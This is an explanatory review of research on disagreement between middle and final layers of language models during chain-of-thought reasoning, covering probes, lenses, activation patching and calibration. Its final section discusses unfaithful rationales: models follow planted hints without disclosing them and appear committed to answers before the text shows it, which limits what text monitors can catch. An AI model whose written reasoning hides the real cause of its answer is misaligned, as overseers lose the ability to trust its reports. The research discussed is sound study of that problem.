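# Disagreement between middle and final layers of language models during chain-of-thought reasoning, and what it implies for reliability

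## How a model builds an answer layer by layer, and how its layers are read

A large language model computes each word in stages called layers, and researchers can stop at any layer and work out which word the model would have produced from there. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought, or rationale), the answer read from its middle layers sometimes differs from the one its last layer produces. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that this disagreement was typically greater for wrong answers than for right ones. Whether it can serve as a warning sign depends on what the layers do and how much researchers can learn by reading them.

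### The experiment and its running example

In work presented at the NeurIPS conference, Xie and colleagues used four open models: Meta's Llama-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All four are base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so the researchers included a few worked examples in the prompt to get them to reason. The models date from 2023 and are small by current standards, which limits how far the results apply to newer systems.

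The questions came from four datasets, which the researchers put into a true-or-false format:

- BoolQ pairs a short passage with a question about it, such as whether there is such a thing as a fainting goat.
- CoinFlip lists people who do or do not flip a coin, and the model has to track which side is up.
- PrOntoQA requires a three-step deduction from rules about invented kinds of thing, so that knowledge of the world is no help.
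- ProofWriter also requires three steps of deduction, with ordinary words in place of invented ones.

BoolQ contributed 2,474 questions and each of the others contributed 500. Half the answers are "True", so guessing scores 50%. The format also keeps the whole answer to one token (a word or piece of a word), so that researchers can compare all the layers at the single position where the model is about to write it.

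The datasets differ greatly in difficulty. With one rationale per question and predictions balanced evenly between the two labels, accuracy on CoinFlip ranged from 71.2% for the smaller Llama to 98.8% for Mixtral. On PrOntoQA it ranged from 51.7% to 57.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

One PrOntoQA question serves as an example throughout. It lists seventeen rules and one fact, that Polly is a jompus, and the model must judge whether Polly is amenable. Only three of the rules matter: every jompus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a yumpus, and no yumpus is amenable. The answer is therefore "False". Mistral-7B wrote one rationale that follows this chain and ends in "False", though it also mentions, harmlessly, that tumpuses are floral. Another of its rationales reads in full: "Polly is a jompus. Jompuses are impuses. Impuses are amenable. Polly is amenable. True". The question includes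 the rule that impuses are amenable, but nothing in it implies that jompuses are impuses. The model invented that link and then reasoned correctly from it. Among the rationales it sampled for this question, the sound one showed the most agreement between layers and the faulty one the least.

### A running sum

All four models are decoder-only transformers, the standard design for models that generate text. For every token position the model holds a vector, its hidden state, which in Mistral-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The hidden state starts out as little more than a code for the token itself. Each layer (Mistral-7B has 32) then adds two things to it. The attention output carries information over from other positions: at the word "Polly", say, from the place where the question introduced her. The feed-forward output comes from a small network that works on one position at a time and transforms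 what is already there, often supplying stored knowledge. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FFN}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Applying this from the first layer to the last, layer $L$, gives a plain sum:

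$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{FFN}_k(h'_k)\Big).$$

The formulas leave out normalisation, a rescaling that keeps the numbers in range. (The version that Xie and colleagues print also leaves the attention output out of the outer sum, though the models they used do add it.)

A last step, the unembedding, turns the final hidden state into probabilities. A matrix $W_U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

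$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\big).$$

For the question about Polly, only two rows matter much, $w_{\text{True}}$ and $w_{\text{False}}$. Apart from the rescaling, the model scores "True" above "False" exactly when $(w_{\text{True}} - w_{\text{False}})\cdot h_L$ is positive. Since $h_L$ is a sum, so is this quantity, and every attention and feed-forward output raises or lowers it. Layers can only add to the sum, not delete earlier terms. If the total is negative ("False") after layer 20 and positive ("True") after layer 32, then layers 21 to 32 added enough to outweigh the earlier total.

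Xie and colleagues follow the model's computation along two easily confused directions. The first runs across the text. Each run of the model produces one token, which is added to the input for the next run. Through attention, a position can take in information only from itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states at "Polly is a tumpus" stay the same as the rationale grows, and new positions draw on them. The lowest layers cannot use a result that exists only in the upper layers, but once the model writes the result down, they can use it at the next position. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, cite theoretical work that explains the benefit of chains of thought in this way, as extra effective depth.

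The other direction goes up through the layers at a single position. Layer disagreement here refers only to differences in this direction. When the rationale is finished and the model is about to write "True" or "False", the comparison is between what can be read from layer 16 or layer 25 at that position and the output of layer 32. A rationale that calls Polly amenable in one sentence and not amenable in the next contradicts itself in the text, which is not layer disagreement.

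### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether particular information can be read from them. For PrOntoQA, researchers collect the hidden states $h_\ell$ at a chosen layer $\ell$ for several hundred questions, label each with the correct answer, and fit weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $\hat{y} = g(Wh_\ell + b)$ matches the labels, where $g$ turns the score into a prediction. If the probe then does well on new questions, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the correct answer and that a weighted sum can extract.

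A probe's success is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the classifier learns from labels that the model never sees and may rely on an accidental regularity in the data. As one safeguard, Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on random labels and comparing the two probes' accuracy. Even if a probe passes this test, the model may not use the information, because later layers may ignore it. If a probe fails, the information may be absent, or it may be present in a form too complex for a linear classifier to detect.

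In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan (2026) used probes on hidden states to distinguish rationales that would go wrong from those that would not. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.79 at the first reasoning step, before any error had appeared in the text. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case of one kind above a random case of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) Yuan calls this signal error awareness, but it could just as well reflect how hard the question is, and the probes' accuracy alone is not enough to tell which it reflects.

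### Lenses

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, needs no training and no labels. It takes the running sum after layer $\ell$, drops everything the later layers would have added, and applies the model's own unembedding:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)\big).$$

The token with the highest probability is that layer's latent prediction. On the Polly question, the lens would give a "True" or "False" for each of the 32 layers. The lens is closer to the model's behaviour than a probe is, because it uses the same step the model uses to produce its output.

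But ordinary training corrects only the last layer's prediction, so the state at layer 16 need not make sense under the unembedding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. Averaged over many texts, its predictions differed from the final layer's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits. Such a bias can make layers appear to disagree when the model has changed nothing of substance. Xie and colleagues found such a bias in Llama-2-7B and corrected for it layer by layer.

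Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It inserts a trained correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, before the unembedding:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

Training adjusts the correction to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the final layer's. The target is the model's own output, right or wrong, so the lens cannot have learned the correct answers from labels. The corrected readings were much less biased than the uncorrected ones and predicted text better across the models tested.

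The tuned lens can hide disagreement between layers because it is trained to predict the model's final output. It tends to agree with that output and may miss an intermediate state that pointed to a different answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, still chose the tuned lens because they thought the logit lens unreliable in early layers. Curth and colleagues kept the logit lens because they wanted to know how close a state already is to one that yields the answer, rather than what further processing would make of it. The choice may matter less in practice, at least for coarse questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that when both lenses were used to classify whether a model had already committed to its answer at a given reasoning step, they agreed at least 99.2% of the time in four combinations of model and benchmark. Patchscopes,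 a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model put its content into words, agreed with the logit lens on only about three quarters of the steps.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens estimates how a small change to a hidden state would shift the model's output at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. In the middle layers it picks up words for what the model is working on, and in the last few layers it picks up the next token instead. If this holds generally, a middle layer may not contain a prediction of the next token at all, and a mismatch between it and the last layer may not be a conflict between two answers.

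### Activation patching

Probes and lenses read a model's hidden states without changing them. In activation patching, researchers instead copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe the output. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". A third run uses the Colosseum prompt but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that single state was enough to produce that answer.

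Curth and colleagues use a graded version on short stories about family relations. They change one word, "brother" to "father" for example, so that the model's answer changes from $o$ to $c$, and then copy states from the original run into the altered one. Writing $D$ for the score of $o$ minus the score of $c$, the recovery is

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{altered}}}\right),$$

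which is 0 when the copy has no effect and 1 when it fully restores the original answer. Where the copy works is informative. If it works at the changed word in layer 10, the later positions have not yet taken over the information from that word, or the last position will still fetch it from there directly. If it works at the last position before the final layer, everything the answer needs from that word has already arrived.

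The two Polly rationales would make a poor pair for this test because they differ in length and in most of their sentences. A better pair would differ in only one rule, so that the copied state carries over as little else as possible. In Yuan's patching experiment, copying hidden states from correct rationales into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to 0%. Yuan concludes that the error signal is diagnostic but has no causal role. The result shows that this intervention cannot fix answers, but it is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use the signal, because a whole hidden state from another text carries much other information that could have caused the collapse. A patch that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

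### Calibration and self-consistency

To use layer disagreement as a guide to trust, one has to turn it into a confidence score, and a score can be good in two ways. Calibration, as *Certainty robustness* (2026) defines it, is the match between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, four in five should be right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

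A score ranks answers well if those with higher scores are right more often, which is a weaker requirement than calibration. Suppose a score gives 0.99 to answers that are right 70% of the time and 0.90 to answers that are right half the time. It ranks the two groups correctly but is badly overconfident about both. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that two kinds of probe on a forecasting model's hidden states were about equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, but one kind was persistently overconfident and the other was far better calibrated. The condition that Xie and colleagues call calibration concerns only ranking. It requires one answer to score at least as high as another exactly when it is at least as likely to be right, so a score can meet it without its values being usable as probabilities.

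Self-consistency is an older way to get more dependable answers from a model. It samples several rationales for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and takes the most common answer. It compares finished answers from separate runs, and it fails when the same mistake is common. If most of Mistral-7B's rationales about Polly had invented the link from jompuses to impuses, the vote would have gone to "True". Internal consistency, which Xie and colleagues built from layer disagreement, compares the layers' latent predictions with the final one within a single run, so it can weight two rationales differently even when they give the same answer.

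## What can be extracted from hidden states as the rationale grows

Before comparing the layers' predictions, Xie and colleagues used linear probes to see where in the model, and when in the rationale, the correct answer becomes readable. This smaller experiment gave them the idea behind the rest of their paper, that the middle layers hold information the later layers fail to use.

### Probing every step and every layer

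The experiment tested only Llama-2-7B, on PrOntoQA. The prompt contained four worked examples, and the model wrote its rationale by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. Each sentence of the rationale counted as one reasoning step. The sound rationale about Polly, for instance, begins with "Polly is a jompus" and reaches "Polly is not amenable" seven sentences later. The researchers recorded the hidden state after each layer at the last token of each step. They then used logistic regression to train a separate probe, a binary classifier, for each combination of step and layer.

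The label was the true answer to the question, regardless of the model's own answer. The researchers trained the classifier on a random 80% of the questions and validated it on the other 20%. A classifier with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred labels perfectly even if the labels are random, so the method needs a penalty on large weights. The researchers searched for the best penalty strength between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{6}$.

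Probe accuracy rose steadily as the rationale grew. At the last two steps, it was higher in the middle layers than in the later ones. Xie and colleagues present the accuracies in a heatmap, without exact figures.

### From a late dip to wasted knowledge

Xie and colleagues conclude, with some hedging, that the later layers may not fully use or maintain what the middle layers have captured. Put bluntly, the middle layers know the answer and the final layers waste it. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

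- The gap between middle and later layers is larger than sampling error.
- What the probe finds in the middle layers is something the model has worked out.
- Lower accuracy in the later layers means that the model has lost something it needed at that position.
- The loss makes the model's answers worse.

Sampling error is the easiest to estimate. If the probes used the same 500 questions as the main experiments, validation had 100. An accuracy $a$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$, which for 100 questions is 5 points at an accuracy of 50% and 4 points at 80%. A comparison of two layers on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions on which the two probes differ matter. Suppose the probe at layer 16 is right and the one at layer 30 wrong on 14 questions, and the reverse holds on 6. The gap is then 8 points, with a standard error of

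$$\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{14+6-\frac{(14-6)^2}{100}} = 0.044,$$

or 4.4 points, so even a gap of this size would be less than two standard errors from zero. Seeing the same dip in several neighbouring layers adds little, since each layer only adds to the state before it and a chance fluctuation will tend to carry over. The choice of penalty may have inflated the figures a little as well. The researchers mention only a training and a validation subset, and if they picked the penalty by its accuracy on the validation questions, all the accuracies are somewhat too high.

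It is harder to tell whether the model has worked out the answer, because a probe near the end of a rationale may only be detecting a conclusion already stated in the text. The sound Polly rationale, for example, contains the words "not amenable" by its last sentence. A classifier trained only on the text would show how much of a probe's performance this explains, but Xie and colleagues did not report one. Mendi and Bent (2026) did in *Why2Speak*. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should speak up at a given moment in a group conversation, and trained probes to predict the decision. Before the model began to reason, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. They stayed near that level through three quarters of the rationale, then jumped to 0.98 at its end. Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that point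 may recover what the model has just written rather than the computation behind it.

Their results also show that information does not always build up along a rationale. A probe trained to predict which of five kinds of help the conversation needed scored 0.51 before the reasoning started and 0.34 at its end. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.29 at the end. The steady rise in Xie and colleagues' experiment was measured for one target, the truth of the proposition that the rationale was meant to settle.

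Llama-2-7B's score on PrOntoQA makes it harder to argue that the probes only read back the text. The model got 51.7% with one greedy rationale and 49.0% with a vote over 40, which is no better than guessing. If its written conclusions were right no more often than its answers, a probe that merely copied them would also score about 50% on the true labels. Accuracy clearly above that would need another explanation. The model may have written a correct conclusion and then labelled it wrongly, with "True" in place of "False", or it may have held correct information that never reached the text, as Xie and colleagues favour.

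Alternatively, the probe may have worked out part of the answer itself. Each of the PrOntoQA questions that Xie and colleagues print contains two opposing rules about the property asked about. In the question about Polly, the rules are that impuses are amenable and that yumpuses are not. The hard part is working out which rule applies. If the hidden state contains some of the information needed for that, a classifier trained on 400 correct answers might learn to combine it in a way the model never does. The classifier might also learn a coincidence of wording that correlates with "True". The random-label control that Barez and colleagues recommend would show how easily these probes can fit arbitrary labels, but it would not detect a coincidence of wording.

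Other settings provide better evidence that hidden states contain information that is not apparent from the text. Yuan trained probes on hidden states, and classifiers on only surface features of the text, to detect rationales that go wrong. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.95, about 0.20 above the text classifiers, and the advantage held across nine models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. A stronger classifier using the same text might close part of the gap.

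### What the last layers have to do

A drop in the later layers doesn't necessarily harm the model's reasoning, because the last layer has to produce the next token, and at most step ends that token is not the answer. After "Every yumpus is not amenable", for example, the next word in the rationale is "Polly", and "True" or "False" may well be harder to extract from a state that is being used to produce that word. When the model reaches the answer, attention can still retrieve the necessary information from the middle layers at earlier positions.

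Two other probing studies fit the explanation that the late dip depends on whether the probe's target is also the next thing the model has to write. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), probes for the final answer were applied to the first five tokens of the rationale, long before the model had to answer, and worked best between the middle and the last layer. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) probed for the result of each calculation when the model was about to produce it. The best probes improved with depth and levelled off in the last three or four layers, at 80% to 90% accuracy for the correct result, with no late dip. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

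The dip would be more informative at the one position where the answer comes next. In another analysis, Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama-2-7B's last hidden state for the answer token to predict the model's own answer, and it was right 96.3% of the time on PrOntoQA. Accuracy was lower when they used the true answers as labels, which they attributed to the model not always knowing the correct answer. If the model is often wrong, a probe for the true answer will do poorly on a last layer that encodes the model's own answer, even if no earlier layer ever held the right one.

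A model that scores at chance may be losing the right answer or never finding it, and its score alone cannot show which. One check would be whether the model errs more often on questions where the middle-layer probe is right and the late-layer probe is wrong. Another would be to run the probes on tasks where the model succeeds. Mixtral got almost every CoinFlip question right, so a late dip in probe accuracy there could hardly be hurting its answers.

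The probe experiment makes it plausible that the correct answer becomes easier to extract as Llama-2-7B writes its rationale, though the experiment doesn't control for the text. It gives little support to the claim that the later layers fail to use that answer.

### Present, usable and used

Even a perfectly accurate probe could not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which also trains a probe at each layer to predict the truth value at the end of each PrOntoQA step, notes this limitation. Xie and colleagues also note it. They write that probe accuracy indicates "extractability", and they turned to the logit lens for that reason.

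A hidden state can also contain information that the model could use but doesn't. Suppose that during the faulty Polly rationale, a hidden state at layer 18 encodes that Polly is not amenable. A probe might detect this. If researchers copy the state into another run and that run answers "False", the model's later layers can evidently use it. But the original run contained the same state and answered "True". To show that the original run used the state, researchers would need to alter it in that run and see whether the answer changed.

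### Copying reasoning states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested on a large scale whether states from a rationale are usable in this sense. They worked with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both trained to follow instructions, and with the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems. For each question they did the following:

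1. They had the model solve the question step by step, and stored the hidden states of the tokens in its rationale.
2. They gave the model the same question again, with an instruction to answer with the final number only and show no steps.
3. At one layer, they replaced the hidden state at the last position of this second prompt with a stored state from the same layer.
4. They let the model continue from there for up to 400 tokens, and counted the patch as a success if the last number it wrote was correct.

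They repeated the last two steps for every token of the rationale, at every second layer and the final one. Without any patch, Llama got 8.7% of the questions right when it answered directly and 84.6% when it wrote a rationale. At least one patch led to the correct answer on 99.5% of the questions for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen. Llama's patching runs included 211 wrong rationales, and all but six of them had at least one state that could still produce the right answer.

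In one question, Josh buys a house for \$80,000 and spends \$50,000 on repairs, which raise the house's value by 150%. Llama's rationale counted the repairs as part of the new value and gave a profit of \$120,000. When one hidden state from that rationale was copied into the direct run, at the word "increases", the model wrote that the house was now worth \$200,000 and correctly gave the profit as \$70,000.

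### How much of the recovery comes from searching

The 99.5% counts a question as recovered if any patch works, and there are a great many patches. A Llama rationale on this benchmark runs to roughly 170 tokens, which at 16 layers or more makes over 2,700 attempts per question. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of hitting the right number by luck, the chance of at least one hit would be

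$$1-(1-0.002)^{2700} \approx 0.996.$$

This is only an illustration, because neighbouring tokens and layers have similar states, so the attempts are not independent. But some of the recoveries look like luck. One question asks what James pays for birthday candles for his two sons, one aged 12 and the other four years younger, when a pack of five costs \$3. The correct answer is \$12. In the example that Mehrafarin and colleagues print, the patched run wrote only "12", which is also the older son's age.

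To check that the content of the copied states matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% still led to the correct answer. When they mixed noise into the original states instead, the success rate fell as the noise increased, from 82.5% with a little noise to 33.3% with a lot. Content therefore matters for individual patches. The control is weaker evidence about the 99.5%, because it doesn't show how many questions a search over thousands of random vectors would recover. That number could be substantial, given that random vectors succeeded about a fifth of the time even among patches chosen because they had worked.

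For a fairer figure, the researchers looked for the single combination of relative position and layer that recovered the most questions. When the model could write at length, the best combination in the first quarter of the rationale recovered 71% or 80% of the questions, depending on the length limit. No single combination in the later quarters recovered more than 24%. The researchers chose the best combination after seeing the results, but this test is still far stricter than counting a question as recovered if any of 2,700 locations works.

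That 80% is close to the 84.6% Llama gets by reasoning in the ordinary way, which suggests that a patch might work mainly by cancelling the instruction to show no steps. The direct run still includes the question, and once it starts to reason it will usually get the answer by itself. Several results fit this explanation. States from the first quarter of the rationale succeeded most often (33.6% of patches, against 22.0% in the last quarter), although little of the calculation has happened by then. Answers were right 62.5% of the time when a patch led Llama to write out full reasoning, but 10.8% of the time when it led to a bare answer, hardly more than the 8.7% without any patch.

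Only the unembedding comes after the last layer, so a state copied there can determine only the next word. The model works out everything after that from the question and the words it has written so far. Yet in Qwen, patching succeeded most often at the last layer, at 35.3%. The state that corrected Josh's profit also came from the last layer, layer 32 of Llama. In that case, the model worked out the solution anew once it had a different first word, rather than reading it from the copied state.

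This does not explain everything. With fewer than 25 tokens to write, the model has little room to reason, yet some patches from late in the rationale still worked. States that hold a nearly finished answer therefore seem to exist, but their locations seem to vary from question to question, since recovering many questions that way required searching at least 50 locations.

Successful patches were also much more common when the rationale itself had been correct. For each question, Mehrafarin and colleagues computed the share of all patches that succeeded. In Llama they then compared each of the 1,108 questions with a correct rationale to each of the 211 with a wrong one. The correct rationale had the higher share in 82% of the pairs:

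$$\frac{191{,}865.5}{1{,}108\times 211}\approx 0.82.$$

The numerator is the number of pairs in which the correct rationale ranked higher, with ties counted as half. Among the wrong rationales, the median share of successful patches was 8.1%, or some 200 patches per question, so recovery did not usually depend on a single successful patch. The researchers interpret the difference as a sign that correct rationales carry the solution more consistently. Question difficulty could produce the same pattern, because questions that the model solves in its first rationale are easier on average, and any patch that restarts its reasoning will succeed on them more often.

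### Directions built from the states that work

In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) asked whether the states that produce correct answers when patched have anything in common. They extended the patching to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, date questions and film recommendations, and restricted it to three late layers. A state counts as recovering if copying it into the direct run gives the correct answer, and as failed otherwise. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

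Linear probes distinguished the two kinds on unseen questions, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Early tokens recover more often than late ones, so a probe could do well from a state's position in the rationale alone. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by 0.28 and 0.26 on average, which rules out position as the main explanation. The probes may still rely partly on how easy the question is or on the type of word, which also affects patching success. In the earlier GSM8K experiment with Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time and patches from punctuation 16.1%.

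The researchers then used the states to steer the model. For each question they averaged the recovering states into a vector $c^+$ and the failed ones into $c^-$, and formed the direction

$$d \propto c^+ - 0.5\,c^-.$$

Before the model wrote anything, they turned the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point along $d$ and kept its length unchanged. They did this once per question, at layer 29 of 32 in Llama and layer 25 of 28 in Qwen. Average accuracy over the 25 tasks changed as follows:

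| How the model answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 46% | 52% |
| With a written rationale | 69% | 77% |
| Directly, turned towards the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Directly, turned towards the question's failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Directly, turned towards the average direction of the task | 46% | 50% |

With a separate direction for each question, the models were more accurate than when they wrote rationales, and they wrote 19 tokens on average instead of about 200. Llama also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had answered wrongly both with and without a rationale, and Qwen correctly answered 70% of its own.

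These figures don't measure how well the method would do on a new question, because finding each direction requires knowing the correct answer. On a true-or-false task, this comes close to giving the answer away. If the answer is "True", the recovering states are those that make the model write "True", and their average can push it towards that word. On Boolean Expressions, one such task, accuracy rose to 100% in both models, which wrote only two or three tokens per question. GSM8K is less open to this objection, since its answers can be any number and the model still had to calculate. Llama's accuracy there rose from 9% to 86%, about what it achieves with a full rationale, and it wrote 39 tokens instead of 179. Its short working shows that much of an ordinary rationale is unnecessary for these questions.

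Using a task's average direction, which cannot contain the answer to any one question, did not improve accuracy overall. It raised accuracy by more than ten points on only two tasks, GSM8K and Multistep Arithmetic. On Multistep Arithmetic, it raised Llama from 0% to 48%. Direct answers nearly always fail on these two tasks and written steps help a great deal, so a shared push towards writing steps would explain the gain. Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained a model to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt, without the rationale or the correct answer, but accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

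## Whether a readable answer is a settled decision

A model may not have settled on an answer just because researchers can read one from its hidden states halfway through the rationale. Several studies from 2026 conclude, or come close to concluding, that the model has already decided by then and that the rest of the rationale is for show. The mismatch they describe differs from the one Xie and colleagues measured between layers, and both differ from the older worry that a rationale may misstate the reasons for an answer.

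### Three kinds of mismatch

- Layer disagreement is a difference between layers at the same token position.
- Early commitment is a difference between the hidden states and the text so far: the model has settled on its answer, but a reader of the rationale cannot yet tell.
- Unfaithfulness is a difference between the rationale and the real cause of the answer.

Each can occur without the other two. Imagine three runs on the question about Polly, all of which end in the correct answer, "False".

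In one run, the model works out each step of its reasoning as it writes it, and its hidden states show no sign of the answer until the text says that Polly is not amenable. The layers nevertheless disagree at the answer token, where layer 16 still favours "True" under the logit lens and layer 32 produces "False".

In another run, the model applies the three relevant rules while it processes the question, which settles the answer before the rationale begins. It then writes out the same three rules, and its layers agree at the answer token. The rationale follows the decision but gives the real reasons for it, so this run shows only early commitment.

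In the last run, the prompt includes a remark that the answer is probably "False", and the model answers "False" because of it. The rationale opens with "Polly is not amenable" and cites the rules but never mentions the remark, so it is unfaithful, even though its opening words reveal the answer and the layers agree.

Unfaithfulness of this last kind is common in tests designed to provoke it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites an evaluation that planted hints in benchmark questions, in which models disclosed their use of a hint in less than 20% of samples. A check for layer disagreement could miss such cases, because following a hint doesn't require the layers to disagree.

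### Answers readable before the text reveals them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for early commitment in two large models trained to reason at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with 120 billion. Their questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All had four options. At many points along each rationale, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

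- An attention probe used the hidden states at one layer, from every position up to that point.
- Forced answering cut the rationale off and made the model choose a letter immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the text and named the answer the model seemed to have reached, or "N/A" if there was none yet.

An attention probe learns which positions to rely on. In its simplest form, it computes

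$$p_t=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(W\sum_{i\le t}a_i h_i\Big),\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q\cdot h_j}},$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, and training sets the vector $q$ and the matrix $W$. The labels were the model's own final answers, right or wrong. On held-out MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 88.0% accuracy across all positions. An ordinary linear probe, which sees one position at a time, managed 31.9%, and an attention probe trained on random labels 28.2%, about the level of guessing. The answer was therefore not available at every token, but some tokens did carry it.

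In DeepSeek-R1, the final answer became readable at about layer 20 and stayed readable up to layer 60, near the top of the network. These layers may still have disagreed under the logit lens, because each had its own probe trained to output the final answer. A probe could have recovered that answer from a middle layer even if the logit lens showed the layer favouring a different one.

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the rationale, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over each 5% of the rationale. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two datasets was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

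The measure depends on the monitor's instructions, which were to answer "N/A" rather than guess too early. The monitor therefore had to start low, and its slope was bound to differ from the probe's wherever the probe started high. The figure mostly reflects DeepSeek-R1's ability to answer many MMLU questions, but few GPQA questions, without a rationale. This fits with larger models being able to recall more answers outright. Among smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the best probe's accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% at 1.5 billion parameters to 73.4% at 32 billion.

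Two of the MMLU examples show that high probe confidence doesn't prove the model has settled on an answer. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in option B stayed above 90% throughout. Another question asked for the output of a print statement in Python 3. The probe's confidence in the answer that would be right in Python 2 rose to 90% as the model reviewed the options. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Until then, the probe's confidence gave no reason to treat the two cases differently.

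The probe was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, so about one in ten of its 90% readings should be wrong. In 215 of 522 MMLU rationales, the probe's confidence started at 90% or higher and never fell below that. These rationales are the best candidates for early commitment, though researchers can identify them only after each one is complete.

The probe is still useful for saving computation. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the rationale once the probe reached 95% confidence and used its prediction as the answer, they kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens. (Their abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.) Stopping early works if the answer rarely changes after the threshold, even if it still could have changed.

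### Commitment measured by the correct answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* covers more ground, with nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven benchmarks, PrOntoQA among them. The researchers applied the logit lens at the end of each reasoning step and counted the model as committed if the lens gave the answer a probability above 0.3. They then checked whether the text had already stated that answer. With $c_t$ and $s_t$ equal to 1 when the lens and the text respectively show the answer at step $t$, and 0 otherwise, the agreement over a rationale of $T$ steps is

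$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[c_t=s_t].$$

Agreement averaged 61.9% across all combinations of model and benchmark. It ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of planning on graphs, to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average hardly changed when the threshold varied between 0.1 and 0.5.

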